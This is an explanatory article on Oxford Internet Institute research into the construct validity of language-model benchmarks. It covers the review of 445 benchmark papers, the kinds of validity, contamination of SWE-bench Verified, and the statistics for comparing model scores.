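# Oxford Internet Institute research on the validity of language-model benchmarks and on testing models with human users

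## Benchmarks, construct validity and the Oxford researchers

The Oxford Internet Institute is a research and teaching department of the University of Oxford. In 2025 and 2026 a group of its researchers published studies of how people test large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and what conclusions the results can support. In *Measuring what Matters*, one of the two most important studies, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a test of language models, and found weaknesses in nearly all of them. In the other, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which models that did well when tested alone did not help members of the public make better decisions.

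A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. The European Union's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", as the Oxford Internet Institute noted in *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). It therefore matters whether a score means what its readers think it means.

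### From a phenomenon to a claim

The makers of a benchmark start with something they want to know about a model, such as whether it can reason or whether it is harmless. Bean and colleagues call this the phenomenon. Nobody can observe it directly, so the makers choose a task for the model and a metric, the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. People then use the score to make claims about the phenomenon.

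The same chain applies to a message that many users of LinkedIn, the professional networking site, will have seen. The site offers puzzle games, times the players, and tells the fast ones that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an opinion article by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, opens with this example. The phenomenon is intelligence, the task is a puzzle such as sudoku, and the metric is the time taken, which LinkedIn compares with the times of other groups of players. The claim is that fast players are smarter than 95% of CEOs. The times may be accurate, but solving puzzles quickly does not establish that someone is smart. A smaller problem is that the comparison includes only CEOs who play puzzles on LinkedIn.

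GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models give short answers to grade-school word problems and are scored by "exact match", which gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference answer. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for claims close to this task, such as "This model solves most grade-school word problems". They ask for more clarity where readers use it to support much broader claims, such as "This model can reason logically".

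Bean and colleagues use "task" for what machine-learning papers more often call a "dataset", and "phenomenon" for what those papers more often call a "task". They chose these terms because some benchmarks have parts that change, which no fixed dataset captures, and many aim to measure an abstract ability rather than one specific task.

### Where the idea of construct validity comes from

Psychologists' word for the phenomenon is "construct". Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence for a claim about it.

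The term "construct validity" dates from the early 1950s, when a committee of American psychologists tried to specify what to investigate before publishing a psychological test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), gave the idea its classic statement in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They contrasted it with easier cases. An employer who gives applicants a block-handling test wants to know whether the score predicts good work, and can check by waiting to see who works well. Other tests can rest on their content. If the tester can define the whole range of items that matter and samples from it systematically, the test doesn't need to be checked against an outside measure. Traits such as anxiety or hostility have neither a decisive outcome to check against nor an agreed list of items. For these, Cronbach and Meehl wrote, the tester has to ask what could explain the scores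 and look for evidence that separates one explanation from another.

Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one). That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might also sweat over bad marks. In further imaginary findings, scores on X correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They show almost no correlation with social class, vocational aim or general values, which is evidence against the ambition interpretation.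 The anxiety interpretation becomes believable because the current theory of anxiety predicts the correlations that were found and not the ones that were absent.

Two points from this example also apply to language models. First, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test by itself; X predicts sweaty palms equally well whatever it turns out to measure. Second, much of the evidence for validity comes from negative results, because a test that correlates with everything is poor evidence for anything in particular.

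Cronbach and Meehl also allowed that a test can become a better measure than the standard first used to validate it. People accepted the mercury thermometer partly because its readings tended to agree with what felt hot, but they now trust the thermometer over touch.

### How it reached machine learning

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people. Much later, research on fairness played an important part in applying the idea to computing. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, observed that computer scientists tended to treat a measurable stand-in as though it were the thing itself. One of their examples is the risk models used in US healthcare, which select patients for extra support by predicting the cost of their care, on the assumption that patients with the greatest costs have the greatest needs. But cost also depends on access to care,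 and Black and white patients with comparable needs had incurred very different costs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Such a model can predict cost accurately and still measure need badly. Jacobs and Wallach add that construct validity is always a matter of degree, and that researchers support it by argument rather than by completing a checklist.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) applied the idea directly to benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Grover walks through arbitrary rooms, including one only for carrots, and reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which opens onto the outdoors.

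The argument behind the joke is partly historical. Benchmarks began as a way to choose between computers. A buyer ran the same program on several machines and compared them. In the 1980s IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA promoted the common task framework, under which competitors build systems from one public set of training data and a referee scores them. The tasks were narrow ones like speech recognition and translation, so one could sensibly ask whether the test resembled the job. But researchers came to treat scores on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of English-language exercises, as signs of progress in seeing or in understanding language generally. GLUE's makers had no theory of what language understanding consists of to guide their choice of exercises. They gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them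 down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and awkward file formats. Even so, Microsoft said in January 2021 that a model's better-than-human score on GLUE's successor "marks an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues concluded that no finite dataset can represent a general ability, however much it is expanded. They proposed reserving benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors.

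This position is stronger than the one the Oxford group later took. Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote the 2025 review, but it offers advice on building better benchmarks for reasoning and other broad phenomena, and Bean and colleagues describe themselves as optimistic that the field can address the problem. The two papers are consistent on narrow claims. They seem to differ on whether a careful enough definition and a good enough sample of questions could make "reasoning" measurable by a benchmark at all, and neither settles the question. Opinions in 2026 still vary widely. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which cites both papers, concludes that the lack of construct validity leaves many benchmarks largely useless and misleading. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, takes the milder view that they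 are fundamentally broken but fixable.

### The kinds of validity, on one invented test

Cronbach and Meehl listed predictive and content validity alongside construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach, and the Oxford review after them, treat these and several others as aspects of construct validity, which is the more convenient usage here. To see how these aspects differ, suppose, as an invented example, that a company builds a test of 200 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a patient in a tidy paragraph and offers five diagnoses, and the score is the percentage of questions the model gets right. The company claims that a high-scoring model has medical skill.

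The test has *face validity* if it looks like a test of medical skill to someone who knows medicine, and it does. Jacobs and Wallach compare this check to a sniff test; passing it proves little, but a test that fails it is unlikely to do well on the other validity checks.

A test has *content validity* if its questions cover everything important in the phenomenon. This test has clear gaps, because medical skill also includes taking a patient's history and judging how urgent a case is, and the questions require only a diagnosis. Coverage would be even worse if 150 of the 200 questions were about the heart.

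*Ecological validity* is how closely a test resembles the setting that people care about. A multiple-choice medical question comes with the relevant facts already picked out and five options, one of which is certain to be right. Doctors seeing patients have to pick out the relevant facts themselves, without a list of possible answers.

A test has *predictive validity* if its score predicts something outside the test, such as how many diagnoses a model gets wrong during a later year in a clinic. A test that looks nothing like a clinic could still predict those errors, just as a test of handling blocks might predict good factory work, while a very realistic test might not predict them at all.

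*Convergent validity* is whether the scores agree with those from other trusted measures of the same phenomenon. If senior doctors watched the models conduct consultations and graded them, the models that topped the multiple-choice test should also rank near the top of the doctors' list. Agreement with a second multiple-choice test from the same question bank would be much weaker evidence, since the two tests could share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach warn of this problem in tools that courts use to predict reoffending, where scores that all treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes will agree with one another and give false reassurance.

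A test has *discriminant validity* if its scores don't reflect things it wasn't meant to measure. Suppose the company's software accepts answers only in a strict computer-readable format. A model that gives the correct diagnosis in the wrong format is then marked wrong, so the ranking partly reflects skill at formatting.

These six kinds of validity do not add up to a single score. For a hospital deciding whether to let patients consult the model, poor ecological and predictive validity would outweigh any strength in the other four. A researcher comparing two versions of one model might reasonably care most about the last.

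### The researchers and their publications

The work comes from two research groups at the institute. Adam Mahdi, an associate professor who came from biomedical engineering in 2021, leads the Reasoning with Machines Lab. The lab studies how to assess what AI systems can do and how people interact with them, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Reasoning with Machines AI Lab*. Luc Rocher, also an associate professor, leads the Synthetic Society Lab, which studies more broadly how data, digital infrastructure and algorithms affect society, according to the lab's *About the lab*. Mahdi and Rocher are the senior authors on both main papers.

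Andrew Bean is the lead author of both the review and the trial. Bean has been a doctoral student at the institute since 2022, with Mahdi and Rocher as advisers, and had already helped to build LINGOLY, a 2024 benchmark of linguistics-olympiad puzzles in rare and extinct languages. The criticism therefore comes from people who make these tests themselves. The review and the trial use quite different methods, but they come from one close group rather than two independent teams.

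Both papers have co-authors from outside Oxford. The review has 42 authors, including researchers from Stanford, Yale, UC Berkeley and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The medical paper has a smaller team that includes practising doctors and staff of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes its own benchmarks.

The medical trial came out first, as a preprint in April 2025. The benchmark review followed on 3 November 2025, and the researchers presented it that December at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. *Nature Medicine* accepted the trial in October 2025 and published it on 9 February 2026.

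Both papers concern what can be inferred from a score. When the Oxford Internet Institute announced the review, it gave the example of a model that does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, which leads people to credit it with a doctor's expertise. That inference has two steps. The first is from exam marks to medical ability, and the review is mostly about steps of that kind. The second is from the model's ability to how much it helps a worried person who types in some symptoms and has to decide whether to call an ambulance. The trial tested this second step, which no exam score covers.

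## What the review of 445 benchmarks did and found

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers give a reason to think their scores are good evidence of the ability being tested, for example that exam marks show medical ability. They read papers introducing new benchmarks and recorded how the makers defined the phenomenon, chose the tasks, scored the answers and defended the result. They did not run any models or re-mark any answers.

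### From 46,114 papers to 445

Bean and colleagues searched six leading conferences. They covered 2018 to 2024 for the three general machine-learning meetings (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) and 2020 to 2024 for the three that specialise in language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). The search yielded 46,114 papers. The researchers kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained the word "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". Only 14 of these were from 2018 and 2019.

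Many of these papers presented new techniques and mentioned benchmarks only when reporting an improvement. To remove them, the researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen each title and abstract with three questions in turn. This excluded 1,251 papers that did not create a benchmark, 92 that used media other than text and images, and 324 whose main contribution was not the benchmark. Twenty-nine experts in machine learning and language processing then reviewed the remaining 522, also checking that each benchmark was new or substantially changed from an older one, and kept 445.

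The researchers tested the automatic screening by comparing it with their own manual sorting of 50 of the 2,189 papers. The model kept eight of the nine papers that belonged in the review and two that did not. Its F1 score, which combines both kinds of error in one number, was 84%. The two extra papers matter little because an expert would have removed them in the real review, but no human read the papers that the model rejected. If the model missed one eligible paper in nine throughout, the review is missing about 55 benchmarks, though nine papers are far too few to estimate that rate reliably. There is no obvious reason why the missing benchmarks should be much better or worse than the rest.

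### How far the reviewers agreed

For each paper, one reviewer with suitable expertise answered the questions in a codebook. A colleague then sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first reviewer confirmed the sorting. The colleague did not give a second opinion on the paper itself.

Second opinions exist for 46 papers, which the researchers picked at random and gave to two reviewers each. Across 30 questions, the two reviewers agreed 68.1% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur even if both were guessing, so Bean and colleagues also report a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa. If a question has k possible answers, two people who guess blindly will agree 1/k of the time, and

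kappa = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Kappa is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.524 over the 30 questions, which Bean and colleagues describe as moderate consistency. But it varied very widely between questions, and several of the questions behind the best-known findings had some of the lowest values.

| Question for the reviewers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
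| Could this task plausibly measure the phenomenon? | 95.1% | 0.927 |
| Do the claims fit the scope of the definition? | 92.7% | 0.854 |
| Is there a human baseline? | 80.5% | 0.610 |
| Is the definition widely agreed or contested? | 48.8% | 0.317 |
| Do the makers assess their benchmark's validity? | 53.7% | 0.305 |
| How close is the task to real use? | 31.7% | 0.146 |
| How did the makers select the task items? | 37.8% | 0.122 |
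| Do the makers define the phenomenon? | 53.7% | 0.073 |

Reviewers could tick several answers to the question about selecting items, so the percentage is the average overlap between their two sets of answers. For the kappa, Bean and colleagues counted any overlap above 30% as agreement. Even under that lenient rule, agreement was only slightly better than chance.

The last row is the most awkward because two experts reading the same paper agreed on whether it defined what it measures barely more than half the time. Agreement may be even worse than the kappa suggests. Over the whole review, the answer was "yes" for 78% of papers. Two reviewers who each said "yes" to a random 78% of papers would agree about 66% of the time, which is more often than these reviewers did. They evidently had different ideas of what counts as a definition.

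The totals still have some value, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel across hundreds of papers, and a large difference between two totals can remain despite a good deal of noise. But the decimal places in the findings deserve little weight, and the label on any single benchmark deserves even less.

An earlier, much smaller audit was more careful on this point. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark* explains that a team there scored 24 benchmarks, with at least two people reviewing each one independently and then agreeing on every score. Doing that for 445 papers would have taken at least twice the labour, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they made the compromise because of the scale of their review.

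### Definitions

The makers of 78.2% of the benchmarks defined the phenomenon they were measuring. The reviewers judged 52.2% of those definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8% to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 41% of all the benchmarks have a widely agreed definition, 37% have a contested one and 22% have none.

Later summaries blur the distinction between papers that define a contested phenomenon and papers that give no definition. In their opinion article, Bean and colleagues wrote that about half of papers "didn't provide a clear definition" of what they meant to measure. The Oxford Internet Institute similarly wrote in its press release that around half of the benchmarks aim to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. The paper's own figure for missing definitions is 22%. The "half" probably comes from the number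 of contested phenomena. The reviewers marked the phenomenon as contested in 225 papers and agreed in 203, including papers without a definition of their own. But a contested term can have a clear definition. For example, a benchmark maker might define harmlessness as refusing a listed set of dangerous requests. Many people would reject that as an account of harmlessness but still know exactly what the score referred to.

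The reviewers' notes on individual papers show how hard some of these judgements were. The researchers released the notes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. One paper had language models negotiate with each other. Its title referred to "agency", its stated motivation was alignment, and the reviewer thought the benchmark also measured negotiating skill and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe). The reviewer recorded that a definition existed, marked the phenomenon as contested, and added that the benchmark covered too many phenomena to fit the framework neatly.

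Some of the results on definitions are more favourable to the field. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the phenomenon combined several abilities. Where separate measurement was relevant, the reviewers found that the makers had measured the parts separately in 261 cases and had not in 46. The reviewers also judged that a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition 435 times and went beyond it 18 times, and this was one of the questions on which they agreed most. Makers who define "reasoning" as solving certain puzzles, for example, mostly go on to discuss those puzzles. The larger claims may come from people who later quote the score without the definition.

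### Tasks and how the makers chose them

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in ordinary English. About a third (32.3%) used partly real tasks, such as real people's shopping requests on a mock website, and 36.9% used representative tasks, such as exam-style science questions. The largest share, 40.7%, used constructed tasks, which exist only for the test. In one such task, models read invented conversations and answer questions about what each speaker believes. The categories overlap because many benchmarks mix several kinds of task.

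Reviewers found these categories hard to apply, and the released notes on RAGTruth suggest why. In this benchmark, a model looks for unsupported statements in text written by other models. Its reviewer classed this as a complete real task, for which the codebook's example is giving medical advice to real people interactively. Another reader could easily have called it representative. The 10% figure also fits poorly with reviewers' answers to a different question, where they described 119 benchmarks, more than a quarter, as "itself realistic". It is safest to say that complete real-world tasks are a small minority, without relying on the exact figure.

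A benchmark with a realistic task can still mislead if its makers choose the wrong examples. Its items are a sample of all those it could have included, and a score generalizes to the wider set only if the sample resembles it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so the results do not predict how a model will cope with larger numbers.

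Just over half of the benchmark makers (55.2%) deliberately chose items to cover a defined range, at least for part of the benchmark, and 17.1% sampled at random from such a range. Others used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data was easy to get, but it is unclear how many. Bean and colleagues write in their results that 12.3% relied on convenience sampling alone and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which would make 39.3% in all. In their recommendations, they write that 27.0% used it. The total may be 27.0%, because the figures for the other sampling methods include makers who used only that method.

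The figures on reuse contradict each other more plainly. According to the results, 42.6% of benchmarks took data from existing benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources. The recommendations then give 38.2% as the share that reused data from previous benchmarks *or* human exams, but a combined total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Bean and colleagues repeated the 38% in a web summary to illustrate the risk that models have already seen the test material. If the figures in the results are right, at least 42.6% of benchmarks face that risk, and the share could be considerably higher.

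None of these discrepancies changes the general picture, but they matter to anyone who wants to quote a figure. The annotations are public, so a patient reader can recount them.

### Scoring and evidence of validity

Exact matching was the most common scoring method. 81.3% of the benchmarks used it, and 40.7% used nothing else. It works well for arithmetic but badly for questions with several acceptable answers. A language model judged answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and people rated them in 13.0%.

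The finding the researchers have publicised most is that 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without either, readers cannot tell a real difference between two models from luck. Suppose two equally good models each answer 200 questions, and each has about an 82% chance of getting any one right. Their scores would differ by at least four percentage points in roughly three out of ten such comparisons. Many published rankings depend on smaller gaps, though their tests are often longer.

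The 16.0% includes benchmarks that reported uncertainty estimates as well as those that ran statistical tests, but Bean and colleagues later describe it as the share that "conducted any statistical testing", and the web summary also mentions only tests. If some of those benchmarks reported only a margin of error, the share with formal tests is below 16.0%. The question about statistics is also not among the 30 on which the researchers measured agreement, so it is unknown how consistently reviewers answered it. It seems easier to judge than most, since reviewers can simply check whether an error bar is present.

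Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, but the reviewers set a low bar. They counted SWT-Bench, which asks models to write tests that reproduce reported software bugs. The evidence its reviewer noted was the paper's acknowledgement that all the problems were in Python. RAGTruth counted for its descriptive statistics and quality checks. This information is useful, but it falls well short of the evidence Cronbach and Meehl had in mind when they asked what else could explain a score.

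Comparisons with something outside the benchmark were less common. The makers compared results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena in 35.2% of cases and with human performance in 32.4%. Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting. According to the appendix, however, reviewers found an actual comparison between benchmark results and results from a more realistic setting in only 23 cases, about 5% of the total. The 31.2% seems to consist mostly of the 119 benchmarks that reviewers already considered realistic. Bean and colleagues don't mention the 23 cases in the main text, though this may be the most important number in the study for someone deciding whether to rely on a score outside the laboratory.

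### Why nearly every benchmark fell short

Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly all the papers. As support, they chart five key practices and shade the benchmarks that follow the best practice on all five. They do not state what share is shaded, but it cannot exceed 16.0%, the share that follows the best practice on statistical comparison, which is one of the five.

Following all five practices is a demanding standard. If 80% of benchmarks followed each practice, and the practices were unrelated, only about a third would follow all five. The separate figures for each practice are therefore more informative than the headline, and they range from fairly good (definitions) to poor (statistics). Bean and colleagues quote an academic who reviewed the study and said its recommendations are in some sense "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". This could be a complaint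 about the study's lack of novelty or equally about the field, given how many papers passed peer review without following these practices.

Some accounts of the study claimed much more than its data supported. *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests*, a trade-press report in Computing, described hundreds of the most widely used tests as "deeply flawed". The researchers chose benchmarks by conference and keyword, without considering how widely they were used, and missing one practice does not make a benchmark deeply flawed. Bean and colleagues open their web summary with a claim almost as strong, that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters".

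The review found a serious lack of evidence. For a large share of benchmarks, the original paper does not give readers enough reason to infer an ability from a score. This does not establish that those benchmarks are invalid, because the review records what their makers reported, and a benchmark can measure its phenomenon well even if its makers never explained why. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid even though, as they note, its makers conducted no error analysis and would have done well to hold back some questions in case the rest leaked into training data. Later users can also supply evidence that the original paper lacked. Conversely, a maker could define the phenomenon, sample with care, report error bars and argue for validity, and still measure the wrong thing.

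### A later audit that ran the models

Finding out whether benchmarks measure what their makers intend requires looking at the scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined scores from 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of them for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. The team grouped benchmarks that were supposed to measure much the same thing, then checked whether those in each group ranked the models in a similar order. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who had earlier brought construct validity into research on fairness, are co-authors.

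Rankings from different safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, so a model that did well on one test of a safety property could do badly on another test of nominally the same property. Among capability benchmarks, rankings from two reasoning tests were often no more alike than rankings from a reasoning test and a knowledge test, so the separate labels may not correspond to separate abilities. In some cases, the agreement between two benchmarks was due more to a shared format than to a shared subject.

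Desai and colleagues ranked models by their accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, and found that the order resembled rankings from reasoning tests more closely than those from other bias tests. The accuracy score may therefore reflect reasoning more than bias. Companies that release commercial models often report this score as their only measure of bias, so readers could mistake a more capable model for a fairer one.

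Desai and colleagues treat weak agreement between benchmarks as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, though it does not on its own prove the benchmark invalid. Two safety benchmarks may disagree because one of them is invalid, or because their makers hold different but equally reasonable views of what the property is. The weak agreement still fits what Bean and colleagues found in their review. They singled out alignment benchmarks, which concern qualities such as harmlessness, as often having contested definitions, and this is one likely reason that tests with the same label disagree. Because two teams found the same weakness using entirely different methods, this part of the review is more believable than the low agreement between its reviewers would suggest.

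### Which benchmarks the review leaves out

The review covers papers up to the end of 2024. Because the number of eligible papers rose every year, most of the benchmarks were fairly new when the researchers read them, but even the newest are now about two years old. The data cannot show whether practice has improved since then or whether the review has had any effect.

Bean and colleagues also acknowledge that they missed benchmarks from specialised journals and meetings, and those that companies released without peer review. Company researchers are still well represented, since nearly half of the papers in the review had at least one author from industry. But the review leaves out benchmarks that companies published only on their own websites or as preprints, and some of those have been very influential. One example is GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues use to demonstrate their recommendations.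 It came out as a preprint from OpenAI, so it would not have qualified for the review.

Peer review presumably removes some of the weakest work, so unreviewed benchmarks could well be worse on average, although a large company can afford better data and more testing than a university group. The audit by Desai and colleagues does little to settle this. They started with two existing collections of benchmarks and left out any test that needed human scoring or more than one exchange with the model.

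## How to check a benchmark with the eight-part checklist

Bean and colleagues wrote eight recommendations to address the faults they had found, and divided them into a checklist of 28 items. Benchmark makers can use it while designing a test, and anyone else can apply it to an existing one. An interactive version is available online. The checklist has no pass mark, and Bean and colleagues do not expect any benchmark to satisfy every item. They ask makers to publish their answers as an appendix and to explain each item they skipped. Jacobs and Wallach's view of validity implies that these explanations matter more than how many items are ticked.

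Bean and colleagues illustrate their recommendations by applying them to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Current models answer nearly all of its questions correctly, so their scores no longer separate them and the benchmark is mostly of historical interest. It is still a good teaching example because it is simple, and its makers did some things well and left others out.

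### Define the phenomenon

A usable definition lets a stranger decide whether a given question belongs in the benchmark. The makers should also say which aspects of the phenomenon they left out and, if it has several parts, measure each one separately. Where people disagree about a term, saying what it excludes can help, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. If a paper has "reasoning" in its title but never defines it, readers will supply their own meanings and won't be able to tell whether the score applies to the use they have in mind.

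GSM8K does fairly well here. Its makers describe grade-school problems that need only basic arithmetic and are useful for probing "informal reasoning". They attribute the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the score does not separate the two. A model that misreads a problem loses the same mark as one that reads it correctly but reasons badly. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem by how much of each skill it demands.

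Writing a definition takes almost no effort, and there is probably no good reason to skip it. Measuring each part separately takes more work, because each part needs enough questions for its own score. Benchmark makers can reasonably report a combined score when no single measure captures the phenomenon adequately.

### Measure only the phenomenon

Nearly every task also requires abilities the makers did not set out to test, such as putting answers in a strict format. One way to check for this is to give the model ready-made answers and ask it only to format them. If it fails at that too, some of its low score comes from formatting. Makers can also let models retry after a formatting error.

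The software that grades the answers needs checking as well, particularly if it is a language model. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends comparing automated grades with human ones on a representative sample of answers.

In GSM8K the unwanted ability is arithmetic. A model can reason correctly and still multiply two numbers wrongly. The makers gave their own model a calculator for this reason but did not include one in the benchmark, so other teams could test models without one and get scores that were not comparable. Bean and colleagues would let the model answer with an expression such as 3 × 14 − 5 and have the scoring software calculate the result.

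Most of these repairs take little effort, and they are unnecessary when the job requires the extra ability. A company that wants a model to fill in a database, for example, has good reason to count formatting errors against it.

### Sample representative items

The makers should describe the whole range of questions they could have asked and how they chose from it. They might choose at random, or divide the range into groups and draw from each (stratified sampling). The usual failure is to choose whatever questions are easiest to get (convenience sampling) and then make claims about the whole range.

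Bean and colleagues also recommend some questions that would be pointless in an exam for people, such as the same question in several different wordings. Most people would give the same answer each time, but rewording a problem, adding digits to a number or changing an irrelevant detail can alter a language model's answer.

GSM8K's makers gave question writers varied starting prompts, and people tested the questions for reliability before release. Bean and colleagues would add reworded versions of the questions.

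Human checking is the expensive part, especially when makers use a language model to generate thousands of extra questions. Careful sampling can save money, since a small, well-chosen set may support a claim better than a large, haphazard one. No benchmark can test every kind of variation, so makers have to assume that some kinds don't matter. That is reasonable if they state which ones. Makers can skip sampling when the claim is only about the questions in the test, such as "this model passed last year's licensing exam".

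### Acknowledge reused data

Bean and colleagues prefer new questions to recycled ones. Makers who adapt an older dataset should say so, discuss its strengths and weaknesses, explain their changes, and compare models' scores on the old and new versions. GSM8K's makers wrote their problems from scratch, so they didn't need to take these steps.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, is a better illustration. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects and paired each with the change the developers made in response. A model receives the report and the code from before that change, and writes its own solution. Tests that the model cannot see then check whether the solution works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some of the original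 descriptions were too vague and some of the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI therefore worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three experts checking each, and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

Reusing the data was sensible because OpenAI had identified faults in a popular benchmark, could explain how the new version addressed them, and could avoid the much higher cost of collecting new problems. But every problem came from code that anyone, including the companies that train models, could read online.

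### Prepare for contamination

Contamination occurs when test items, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues consider it "basically inevitable", even if no developer deliberately trains on a test, because training datasets are too large for anyone to clean thoroughly. They ask benchmark makers to look for signs of it, check whether their source material appears in common training data, and hold back some questions for later use. Makers can also put a canary string in their files, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for to remove the files from their training data, though it works only if developers do so.

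GSM8K had neither a canary string nor a held-out set of questions. When other researchers later wrote new problems of the same kind, models scored significantly lower on them. Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination.

The evidence is more direct for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, could be solved only by adding a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

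OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, over 15 turns, to see what they could recall. All three reproduced the original solution or exact details of the description for at least some problems. In one case Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification code. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, because improvements increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

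The examples leave little doubt that the models had seen some of the material, but they do not show how much this raised the scores. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, though it did not estimate the effect in percentage points.

The obvious remedy is to keep questions or answers private, as the international network suggests. But outsiders then cannot check whether the questions are any good, so they have to trust the benchmark's makers. With SWE-bench Verified, anyone can inspect the problems and confirm that a particular test is unfair. Private questions also do not stay entirely secret, because testing a commercial model normally means sending them to the company that runs it.

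NeurIPS (2026), the conference where Bean and colleagues presented their review, lets benchmark makers keep a private set of questions, but the published portion must be the main contribution of their paper. Makers may restrict access to the published data only in exceptional cases, such as sensitive medical records. If the public and private sets were made the same way, comparing a model's scores on them can also reveal contamination, because a model that does much better on the public questions has probably been trained on them. A private set requires makers to write extra questions, and it is less necessary if software can generate new ones for each test.

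OpenAI wants more benchmarks like its own GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, though it concedes that this approach is "resource-intensive". For now, it recommends SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

### Use statistics to compare models

Suppose one model scores 80% on a benchmark of 200 questions and another scores 83%. A different selection of 200 questions would have produced somewhat different scores, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For the gap between two models that answered separate sets of questions, it is

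standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 200) ≈ 0.039,

or 3.9 percentage points. Each term is one model's share of right answers multiplied by its share of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, from −4.6 to +10.6 points. The second model could be more than ten points better or nearly five points worse.

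A maker can work out in advance how many questions would be enough. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap if it really exists. For a true gap of three points the calculation is

questions per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 0.03² ≈ 2,600.

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many questions.

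Fortunately, researchers usually give both models the same questions. Suppose that, of the 200, both models get 153 right and 27 wrong, only the first gets 7 right, and only the second gets 13 right. The scores are still 80% and 83%, but only the 20 questions on which the models differ help show which is better. The difficulty of the other 180 affects both scores equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them. The standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and the interval narrows to between −1.4 and +7.4. This still doesn't show that the second model is better, but about 860 questions would now give 80% power to detect a 3-point difference.

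Testing both models on the same questions helps more when their mistakes overlap more. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on about 60 of the 200 questions, and using the same questions would bring no benefit. Usually, though, a question that is hard for one model is also hard for the other. A reader needs each model's result on every question to make the comparison, so a ranking that gives only total scores is not enough.

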